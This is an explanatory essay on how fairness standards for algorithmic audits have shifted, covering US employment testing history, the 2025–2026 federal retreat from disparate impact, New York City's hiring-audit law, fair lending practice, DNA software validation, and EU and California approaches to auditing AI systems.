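Soon after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment, American psychologists were arguing about when a test is fair to different groups. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) found in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that these psychologists had worked out close equivalents of many current fairness metrics by the mid-1970s. In 1968 Anne Cleary defined a test as biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for one group, which is close to calibration. Robert Thorndike proposed in 1971 that employers should select people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed the metric now called equal opportunity, and Robert Linn described the one now called predictive parity.

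The hiring program with base rates of 50% and 30% gets conflicting verdicts from these rules and from the four-fifths rule that followed them.

| Rule | Group A | Group B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorndike, 1971: people selected per qualified applicant | 1.00 | 1.27 | Too generous to group B |
| Cole, 1973: true positive rate | 80% | 80% | Fair |
| Linn, 1973: positive predictive value | 80% | 63% | Too generous to group B |
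| Four-fifths rule, 1978: selection rate | 50% | 38% | Possible adverse impact on group B |

An auditor could have thought in 1971 that the program favoured group B and in 1978 that it harmed that group, even if nobody's values had changed. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick showed that some of the definitions could even give contradictory answers, one for the people selected and another for the people rejected. The debate then faded without being settled.

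### Scoring within groups

US job tests are a clearer case of a change in what was acceptable. The US Employment Service, which refers jobseekers to employers, used an aptitude test on which Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average. From 1981, many state offices stopped ranking everyone together and converted each score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or other). Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages one standard deviation apart. A score halfway between the averages would be at the 69th percentile in the lower-scoring group and the 31st in the higher-scoring one.

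The Justice Department objected in 1986 that adjusting test scores by race was discrimination. In *Fairness in Employment Testing* (Hartigan and Wigdor, 1989), a National Academy of Sciences panel recommended that the offices continue the adjustments. The panel reasoned that the test predicted job performance only modestly, so it wrongly screened out capable minority applicants more often than capable white ones. In 1991 Congress made it illegal to adjust employment test scores by race, sex, religion or national origin.

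An auditor who checked an employment office for demographic parity in 1990 would probably have passed the office, and could have cited the country's leading scientific body in support. By 1992 the same audit report would still have been an accurate record of how many people from each group the office referred, but if it described the scoring, it would also have been evidence of a violation.

### Insurance prices and kidney formulas

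European car insurers used to charge young women less than young men because women had fewer expensive accidents. An EU directive of 2004 banned prices based on sex but let governments make exceptions where the data supported them. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged Belgium's exception, and in March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the clause allowing these exceptions, with effect from 21 December 2012. The ruling did not change the accident statistics, so an auditor who tested whether premiums matched claims for each sex would have kept passing the old prices after insurers could no longer offer them to new customers.

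The ruling left contracts from before the deadline in place. American transplant authorities did the opposite when doctors changed the formula for kidney function. Laboratories estimate kidney function from a waste product in the blood, and the 2009 version of the formula multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20. If a Black patient's result was 18 before the multiplication, the formula raised it to 20.9, and the patient could not start building up waiting time until their kidneys got worse.

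In 2021 a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended a formula for estimating kidney function that leaves out race. The change widened the difference in typical error between Black patients and others. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) reports that the old formula overestimated kidney function by 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in others, a difference of 3.2. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 units in Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 in others, a difference of 7.5. An auditor who compared these errors between the two groups would have preferred the old formula. The task force gave more weight to the harm of treating race as a biological quantity.

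From 2023, the national transplant network required hospitals to review their waiting lists and credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost under the old formula. By the spring of 2024, more than 14,000 patients had received credit, averaging about two years. Hospitals could make these corrections because they still had the blood results and could recalculate each estimate. If they had recorded only that a patient did not yet qualify, nobody could have corrected that record.

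### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The largest current change concerns disparate impact in the United States. The idea entered employment law in 1971 with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which a power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for its better jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the work, and both excluded mostly Black workers. The Supreme Court held that Title VII, the employment section of the 1964 Civil Rights Act, prohibits such barriers even if the employer means no harm.

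Agencies then needed a way to tell when a difference was large enough to matter. A panel advising California's employment regulator came up with the four-fifths rule, which the state published in 1972. By one account, 80% was a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted the rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. An employer whose test had an adverse impact was supposed to validate the test, usually by showing statistically that it predicted performance.

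Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, in the same Act that banned score adjustments. The statute sets out three steps and contains no ratio. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) summarises the steps. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

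Since 2025 federal agencies have withdrawn most of what they had built on this foundation.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | President Trump orders agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority |
| December 2025 | The Justice Department removes disparate impact from its rules for bodies that receive federal money |
| April 2026 | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalises a rule on disparate impact in lending |
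| 9 June 2026 | The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel calls the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional |
| 29 June 2026 | The EEOC rescinds its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action |
| 7 August 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says it will bring no more disparate-impact claims |
| October 2026 | The EEOC votes to drop its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records |
| 8 December 2026 | The EEOC rescinds its guidelines on hiring and promotion and ends annual demographic reports |

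Bradley's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) covers the lending rule. Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026) covers the October vote, and WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026) covers the two decisions of 8 December.

The EEOC has therefore made its decision on the 1978 guidelines, but this does not end their use immediately or at every agency. A rule takes effect only on the date given when the government publishes it, and the EEOC's plan, as National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) described it in July, was for January 2027. The plan also left other agencies' use of the guidelines unchanged. One of those agencies, the government's personnel office, had already deleted its references to the guidelines with effect from 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform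 Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

Title VII remains in force, and workers can still sue under it. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the June opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor legislation. Courts never had to follow the four-fifths rule. The opinion doesn't address age discrimination, which falls under a different statute. The hiring program with an impact ratio of 0.76 could therefore face several different standards at once.

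| Who judges the program | What they look for | Result at a ratio of 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| EEOC under the 1978 guidelines | A ratio below 0.8 | The employer should validate the program |
| EEOC under the June 2026 opinion | A strong sign of intentional discrimination | No violation if the program rationally serves a valid business purpose |
| A federal court hearing a worker's claim | The three steps in the statute | Depends on the evidence at each step |
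| A state regulator with its own disparate-impact law | Effect and justification under state law | Depends on the state |

### What an old finding is still good for

An auditor's 2024 report that an employer's hiring program met the four-fifths rule is still true of that year's applicants, but the employer can no longer count on federal guidelines to give it weight. Validation studies lose more, because courts had long treated the guidelines' method as the accepted way to prove business necessity. National Law Review still advises employers to keep their studies, since the business necessity defence is in the statute and judges may go on using the same principles.

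Under Title VII, an employer that acted in good faith on a written EEOC interpretation can use that as a defence even if the agency later withdraws the interpretation. The defence does not cover decisions made after the withdrawal. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns employers that they can no longer rely on the 1979 guidelines if an employee sues.

The FTC went further and reopened old cases that rested on statistical disparities. It announced that it had agreed to modify the compliance duties of two car dealerships and a former employee of a third. No court had overturned those settlements, and the sales data behind them had not changed.

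The end of demographic reporting affects later audits. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50 had told the EEOC each year how many people of each race and sex worked in each job category. The commission's sole Democrat, Kalpana Kotagal, gave the example of a waste company accused of rejecting qualified women as garbage truck drivers. Its reports showed one woman among roughly 50 employees over four years. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, replied that such reporting tempts employers to discriminate in order to manage their numbers, and that the agency can still demand data in an investigation. Karla Gilbride, a former EEOC general counsel, said in NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) that the reports had helped the agency decide quickly which employers to look at.

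These reports never contained enough information to calculate an impact ratio, which depends on the number of applicants as well as employees. A separate part of the 1978 guidelines requires employers to keep records that do. In July the EEOC listed that part for repeal too, through a slower process with public comment. For an auditor of hiring software, losing those records would be worse than losing the annual reports.

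### The case against disparate impact, and for it

Critics mainly object that a rule against unequal outcomes pushes employers to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city had discriminated against those who passed, because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that disparate impact and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection were bound to conflict. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, today's Court is ready to settle the matter.

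Another complaint is that the rule has no natural limit. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who has offered $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who can name a real job qualification with no disparate impact on any group. Nobody had claimed the money. The FTC adds that many disparities begin outside the institution blamed for them, that judges are good at detecting hidden motives, and that the four-fifths rule is itself suspect. The Office of Legal Counsel also objects to the paperwork, counting between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation for a validation study, depending on the type.

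Defenders of disparate-impact analysis answer that motives are hard to prove. The FTC's statement quotes a former commissioner who called it a critical tool for finding hidden discrimination. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* defends it as a way to address policies that seem neutral but have discriminatory effects. Examining effects matters particularly for software, because a model has no motives and the employer who buys it may not know why it ranks people as it does.

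The critics are right about the incentive. Within-group scoring is a better example than *Ricci*, because it let offices keep using a test with a large disparity by treating people differently by race. But Congress knew about that example in 1991, when it banned the adjustment and kept disparate impact. Heriot's offer shows only that some difference exists almost everywhere, which doesn't mean that almost everyone breaks the law. When Bommasani and colleagues applied the four-fifths rule and a significance test to one supplier's models, about 90% of positions passed for Black applicants. An employer that fails can still justify its practice. The FTC leaves out this second step when it claims that the theory presumes any difference must come from unlawful discrimination.

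The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect intentional discrimination. An employer would only need to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and the opinion treats aptitude tests as presumptively job-related. The workers in *Griggs* would probably have lost under that reading, because the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination.

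The opinion also leaves an employer at legal risk whether or not it acts on an audit. Under the opinion, even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Yet under the third step of the statute, an employer can lose by refusing an equally effective alternative with less impact. Suppose an audit finds a ratio of 0.76 and the supplier offers a second model, just as accurate, with a ratio of 0.9. The employer could face a claim of intentional discrimination if it switches because of the audit, or a claim for refusing the alternative if it doesn't.

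### States that went the other way

Several states tightened their rules over the same period. California's regulations on automated decisions in employment, in force since October 2025, cover disparate impact and make an employer's testing for bias relevant to a claim. The state had also adopted the 1978 guidelines in its own regulations, so a federal vote could not by itself remove the four-fifths rule from the state where it began. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, regardless of intent. In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed rules on disparate impact that also cover automated hiring tools. New York City still requires audits that report impact ratios. California and Illinois also require annual reports similar to those the EEOC has just abolished.

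Colorado's rules have been less stable. Its 2024 AI law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintended differences in impact. Legislators postponed the law to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027 and concentrates on notice, explanations and human review. An auditor who prepared for the 2024 law would have built an assessment around a duty that never took effect.

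A national employer can't simply follow the strictest state. The FTC says in its policy statement that it does not override state law, but that complying with state law won't necessarily protect a company from the FTC. Adjusting scores by race to satisfy a state regulator would violate the 1991 federal ban on the practice. The same hiring program can therefore pass in one state and fail in another, and fixing the failure may violate federal law.

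### A changed norm or a changed enforcer

The federal retreat does not show that Americans have changed their minds about fairness. The EEOC ended demographic reporting by two votes to one, and the FTC adopted its policy by two votes to none. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reports that President Trump removed the FTC's two Democrats in March 2025, which the Supreme Court upheld in June 2026. One more Democratic commissioner could have left the EEOC tied, and a later commission could restore the guidelines. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 passed the Senate by 93 votes to 5. That vote covered many provisions besides the ban on score adjustment, but it is much better evidence of a shared judgement than a commission's majority.

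How an auditor reports a change depends on whether the norm itself has changed or only its enforcer. If only the enforcer has changed, the old criterion still describes what the statute or the public requires, so the auditor can keep it and note that one agency no longer acts on it. If the norm has changed, keeping the old criterion means holding people to a standard that few of them accept. None of the survey evidence on fairness metrics is good enough to show which has happened here.

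An enforcer can also change a norm over time by changing what people expect of each other. Some employers have checked their hiring for disparities mainly because they expected the EEOC and their competitors to do so. If enough employers stop checking, that expectation may disappear. For now, large companies will probably keep collecting the data for these checks, partly because Title VII still requires them to keep records relevant to an investigation.

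### Whether a core stays fixed

One reply is that fairness norms change only at the edges. Nearly everyone, including people on opposite sides of this dispute, agrees that an employer must not turn someone away for being Black or a woman, and an audit could use that rule as its standard. The events of 2026 partly support this reply. The FTC kept its commitment to pursue disparate treatment, and the Office of Legal Counsel still accepts statistics as evidence of intent.

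However, the norm on openly using a protected characteristic changed in three of the earlier cases. The employment offices and the laboratories used race and the insurers used sex, all openly and with expert approval, until somebody with authority stopped them. The same has happened with affirmative action. In 1979 the Supreme Court allowed some voluntary plans that took race into account, and the EEOC issued guidelines to encourage them, but it withdrew those guidelines in 2026. The list of protected groups has also grown. Federal courts disagreed about whether Title VII protected gay workers until the Supreme Court held in 2020 that it does.

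The norm that has lasted is narrower than a ban on disparate treatment, and closer to a ban on disadvantaging people out of contempt for their group. Even that has been federal employment law only since the 1960s. Still, most of the changes have been towards less use of race and sex. An auditor who in 1990 failed every system that used either one would have been stricter than the law at the time, but would seldom have had to reverse a verdict since.

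Such an audit would be stable but would miss a great deal. Until July 1965, Duke Power openly confined its Black employees to the lowest-paid department. On 2 July, the day Title VII took effect, it ended that policy and added aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to work in any other department. An auditor looking only for open discrimination would have failed the company on 1 July and passed it the next day, though no Black employee moved up for another year.

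## Standards set by law

A legislature or regulator can take some of these choices away from auditors by writing the criterion into law. Auditors who must apply the same formula to the same groups should agree more often, and outsiders can check their work. But lawmakers rarely settle every step between the fairness norm and the audit's verdict, and an auditor who follows the rules exactly can still miss the problem that worried the lawmakers.

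### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out the rules as questions and answers. An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice.

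The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by every combination of the two. If the tool decides who advances, the auditor calculates the ratios from each group's selection rate. If it only gives scores, the auditor uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants.

The impact ratio for a combination of sex and race can be much lower than the ratio for either alone. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 white men, 50 of 100 white women, 50 of 100 Black men and 40 of 100 Black women. The impact ratio is 0.82 for both women and Black applicants, but 0.67 for Black women.

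The scoring rate is a weaker measure because few employers interview everyone above the median. If 50 of 100 applicants in each of two groups score above the median, the ratio of their scoring rates is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them come from the first group, the second group's interview rate is a third of the first's.

| | What the city decided | What it left open |
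|---|---|---|
| Metric | Selection or scoring rates, and impact ratios | What ratio is acceptable |
| Groups | Sex, race or ethnicity, and their combinations | Whether to leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data |
| Data | Records of the tool's real use, if there are enough | How many are enough, which period to cover, and how to make test data if there are too few |
| Auditor | Nobody who worked on the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or supplier | Qualifications and methods |
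| Tools covered | Those that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion | Whether a particular tool does so |

The department enforces the law but doesn't approve auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the department's rules leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The most important gap is that the law sets no pass mark. The city standardised the measurement but left readers to judge the results. The department states that the law requires no particular action whatever the results are, although other discrimination laws still apply. The hiring program with a ratio of 0.76 would therefore comply, as would one with a ratio of 1.0.

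Even the list of groups is not fully settled. The city took it from the categories in employers' annual reports to the EEOC, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). Now that the EEOC has voted to end those reports, the city's rule refers to a discontinued federal requirement. Auditors can keep using the old categories, but the city does not control the definition it adopted.

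### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports a search for evidence that employers were complying. In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students checked a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mainly from those that had hired recent Cornell graduates. They searched each employer's website and job listings for up to 30 minutes, as a determined applicant might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

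The other employers may not have broken the law. An employer is covered only if it relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule human judgement, so two companies can use identical software and have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and 23 of the 26 that replied to a follow-up survey said they were not. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the law required one.

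The published reports were reassuring, perhaps too much so, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf et al., 2024) reports that, according to auditors, many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Withholding an audit would be rational, because the city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination suit.

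Gerchick and colleagues later collected every published audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. In this larger set, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results can be consistent because each audit contains many ratios. If 3% of ratios were low and ratios varied independently, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 46% chance of including at least one low ratio.

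Auditors calculated impact ratios differently even though the city's rules gave a formula. Since the formula compares each group with the one that has the highest rate, no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one that did, mainly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. If a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.70 when the small group is included and 0.84 when it is excluded. Under the four-fifths rule, the tool would fail in the first case and pass in the second.

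Missing data create more uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If a group has n known applicants, of whom k advanced, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in the range

k/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (k + x)/(n + x)

If 45 of a group's 100 known applicants are selected and the comparison group's selection rate is 50%, the reported ratio is 0.90. If the group membership of another 20 applicants is unknown, the true ratio could be anything from 0.75 to 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, which assigns all the unknown applicants to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

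Some audits tested hardly anything. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in at least one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. A large enough set of random scores will look fair to every group.

Officials have not agreed on compliance either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. The city has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

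Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law could set a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. Employers would then at least know whether the figure they must publish is acceptable. But just over half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected would have failed a minimum of 0.8 for every ratio, and employers who expected to fail would have even more reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. It would make more sense to settle first which tools the law covers. Wright and colleagues would include any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result.

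### Lenders and their examiners

American lenders have been subject to such rules for far longer. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibit discrimination in lending. Federal examiners visit lenders regularly to check compliance, whether or not anybody has complained, while the EEOC acts almost entirely on complaints. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside suppliers and regulators about how fair lending oversight works in practice.

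The lenders they describe follow broadly similar steps. Staff first rate a model by how directly it affects customers. They then review its inputs, often sorting them into green, yellow and red lists, and remove any that stand in for race or another protected characteristic. Lenders test the riskiest models, such as those that approve loans or set prices, for disparate impact. If the disparity is too large, the lender looks for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

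Except in mortgage lending, lenders generally don't know their customers' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described a method for this in a white paper, and the method spread through the industry. New York City forbids auditors of hiring tools from inferring race. An auditor missing the same data on race would therefore have to estimate it when auditing a bank but leave those applicants out when auditing a hiring tool.

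Beyond this sequence, practice differs widely. Some lenders compare approval rates, as the impact ratio does, and others compare average scores. One lawyer's institution compared the model's predictions with each group's past default rate and considered the model low-risk if it made the disparity no worse. These tests can give opposite results. Suppose 10% of white borrowers and 30% of Black borrowers defaulted in the past, and a model approves 90% and 70% of applicants accordingly. The model passes the comparison with past defaults because its predictions match them, but its impact ratio is 0.78.

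The search for alternatives varies just as much. Lenders usually remove one input at a time and retrain the model, but several interviewees considered this useless for complex models. Some lenders instead build thousands of candidates and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1–2% of the best. There is no agreed limit on how much accuracy a lender should give up. Some modellers refuse to lose any, but one supplier complained that the same firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. Executives make the final decision and can keep the original model if they accept the legal risk.

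Fear of disparate treatment also limits the search. Many lenders keep data on race away from the people who build models, and at some firms the builders can't see the test results either. One engineer described colleagues who learned only that they had to change a model, not what was wrong with it. Another institution gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can run it, in case they work out applicants' race from repeated runs.

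Half a century of law has made testing routine but has not produced a consistent standard. One engineer had hardly seen two institutions test the same way and called the differences "kind of wild". Interviewees mostly blamed regulators for never naming a metric or a threshold. Their explanation is supported by the fact that practice converged on how to estimate race, the one point where the regulator had been specific. Vague rules did let a few lenders adopt newer and apparently better methods, which a detailed rule written years ago might have ruled out. Other lenders did very little, including one that often ran no statistical test on models built from ordinary credit data because it expected to be able to justify them.

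The interviews don't show how common each practice is. The sample included no small lenders or state regulators, and people who work in compliance may describe their employers generously. But nearly all the interviewees said that examinations, more than lawsuits, kept the testing going. The system therefore depends on whoever runs the agencies. The Bureau announced in a memo that it would stop pursuing cases based on statistics alone, even before it removed disparate impact from its lending rule in 2026.

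### Complying with a standard and missing its purpose

New York's auditors and American lenders have little guidance on when a test is good enough. American crime laboratories have had a written standard since 2020, but their audits show that a standard can fail in another way.

The laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret DNA samples that may mix material from several people. The software compares two explanations of a sample and reports a likelihood ratio:

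LR = P(DNA results | the suspect contributed) / P(DNA results | an unknown person contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the results are a thousand times more probable if the suspect contributed than if the suspect did not. The ratio depends partly on the analyst's estimate of how many people's DNA is in the sample. Before using the software in criminal cases, a laboratory must test it on its own samples and find out where it stops being reliable, for example with too many contributors or too little DNA. Federal judges have excluded results from samples outside the range a laboratory had tested.

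The standard ASB 018 describes how to do this testing. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, compared five laboratories' published reports with the standard and concluded that all five could count as compliant but fell short of what it was meant to achieve. Its drafters wanted laboratories to restrict the software's use wherever it had failed in testing. The laboratories avoided calling errors failures and set no such limits. The drafters also wanted tests of the whole process, including the analysts, but the laboratories mostly measured the software's performance. The reports left out details that an outside expert would need to check them.

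Jin and colleagues attribute these gaps to the wording of ASB 018, which leaves important terms undefined and directs laboratories to "address" or "consider" various matters. Laboratories can do this with little or no testing. Five reports are a small sample, and these are audits of accuracy, not fairness. The example is still relevant because judges use such standards to decide whether to trust software. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the evidence. A judge who knows only that a laboratory complied may assume the laboratory found the software's limits.

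If a law told employers only to "consider" disparities between groups, an employer could comply by discussing them at a meeting. Compliance with New York City's required calculations is easier to check, because an auditor either reports an impact ratio or doesn't, but the calculations measure only what the city specified.

### Whether a court's judgement can become a formula

Some lawyers think lawmakers are right not to set a numerical threshold. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued that European discrimination law depends on courts' case-by-case judgements. Judges decide whom to compare with whom, how large a disadvantage has to be and what evidence to accept. They have never applied one threshold consistently, so programmers have no definite rule to write into software. Wachter and colleagues regard this flexibility as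 deliberate, because it lets the law respond to new kinds of discrimination.

For example, British employees once needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal, and in 1985 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had it. In a case about this requirement, the EU's Court of Justice said in 1999 that these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap might be enough if it persisted for years. It left the decision to the British courts. In 2000 a majority of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found that the gap had persisted long enough to count, but that the government had justified the requirement. The impact ratio was 0.89, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, so an auditor using that rule would have stopped before considering how long the gap had lasted or whether the requirement was justified.

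Wachter and colleagues did not reject statistics. They wanted courts and companies to start from a shared measure, which they called conditional demographic disparity. For a given group, an auditor calculates

disparity = (group's share of those rejected) − (group's share of those accepted)

and repeats the calculation among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as having the same qualifications. In the hiring program with base rates of 50% and 30%, group B makes up 62 of the 112 people rejected (55%) and 38 of the 88 accepted (43%), a disparity of 12 percentage points. Among qualified applicants, however, group B makes up 37.5% of both those rejected and those accepted. Among the unqualified, it makes up 58.3% of both. Once the auditor allows for qualifications, the disparity disappears.

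The measure was meant to give judges evidence. The example shows why it couldn't give them a verdict, since the result depends entirely on whether somebody decides that the employer's idea of "qualified" is legitimate. Hilde Weerts and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) that fairness metrics rest on moral assumptions that computer scientists often leave unstated, and that the EU court's reasoning does too. If so, asking judges to choose the conditions makes somebody accountable for the choice but doesn't make it more predictable.

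The measure also has a technical weakness as a common standard, because it varies with the groups' relative sizes. If the program kept its selection rates of 50% and 38%, but group B made up 10% of applicants instead of half, the disparity would fall from 12 points to 4. A company therefore could not use one tolerance for groups of different sizes. Amazon nevertheless built the measure into a bias-checking tool for its cloud customers, so companies can now automate the calculation, though not the judgement about the result.

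Wachter and colleagues are persuasive about verdicts, but their argument doesn't rule out fixed rules at an earlier stage. A legislature can set a numerical threshold for further investigation, like the four-fifths rule, and leave judges to decide whether a disparity is justified. Judges would then at least have comparable figures.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Case-by-case judgement is slow, as the best-known American lawsuit over hiring software shows. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying.

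In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims continue. She accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if they had delegated part of their screening to its software. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that employers using its tools rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and neither ruling decided whether the tools were unfair.

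Local Law 144 requires employers, not suppliers, to obtain an audit, while Lin's reasoning in the case would allow applicants to sue the supplier directly. New York's audits also leave out age, so even perfect published ratios would give a Workday customer no evidence on the age claim.

Lin also considered whether applicants to many different employers had enough in common to sue together. Workday argued that its customers use the software in different ways, but she found that the applicants shared the central question of whether Workday's system for recommending candidates had a disparate impact on older people. Auditors face the same choice between judging a supplier as a whole and judging each job, and the pymetrics records show that this choice can change the verdict. An auditor has to make it before starting work, while a court may revisit it after seeing the evidence.

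### California registers the auditors

California has taken another approach by regulating AI auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that his office called the first of their kind in the country. CIO Dive reports that Senate Bill 813 governs how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, while Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. According to the digest published by CalMatters, the second bill also provides for annual fees and a way to report auditors' misconduct.

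This addresses a weakness in New York, where nobody vets auditors. It would not by itself have prevented the disagreements there over impact ratios, because honest and independent auditors can still choose different comparison groups. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a covered audit is an assessment of the controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An auditor of hiring software would therefore have to take the criterion from the state's discrimination rules, which let employers choose how they test for bias.

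The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing and a separate California system might add to the fragmentation. Its concern that standards would differ from place to place is reasonable, though a state could wait a long time for national and international standards. OpenAI supported the bills and asked Congress for national requirements.

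Newsom signed a more specific audit requirement the next day. As Tobey, Carr and Atleson explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026), companies that run companion chatbots must have independent auditors check whether they follow the state's child safety rules. The legislature created both this audit requirement and the rules that auditors check. The state has until 1 January 2029 to open the general register, and until then anyone can sell an AI audit in California without registering.

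## Standards set by technical committees and companies

The European Union's AI Act sets goals for fairness and relies on technical standards to explain how to meet them. Article 10 requires companies that build high-risk systems, such as programs that sort CVs or score borrowers, to examine their data for possible bias and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. The Act does not specify which metric to use to identify bias or how large a disparity is too large. Davis and Schmidt (2025) write in *Standardised bias?* that the Act thereby outsources difficult moral questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical.

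### How a standard acquires legal force

Those bodies are CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and Britain's BSI. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained the procedure in its reply to a complaint about the committee:

1. The Commission requests a standard. It made its first request for AI in 2023 and replaced it in 2025.
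2. Experts from the national bodies write a draft.
3. The national bodies invite public comments and vote on the draft.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and against its own request.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

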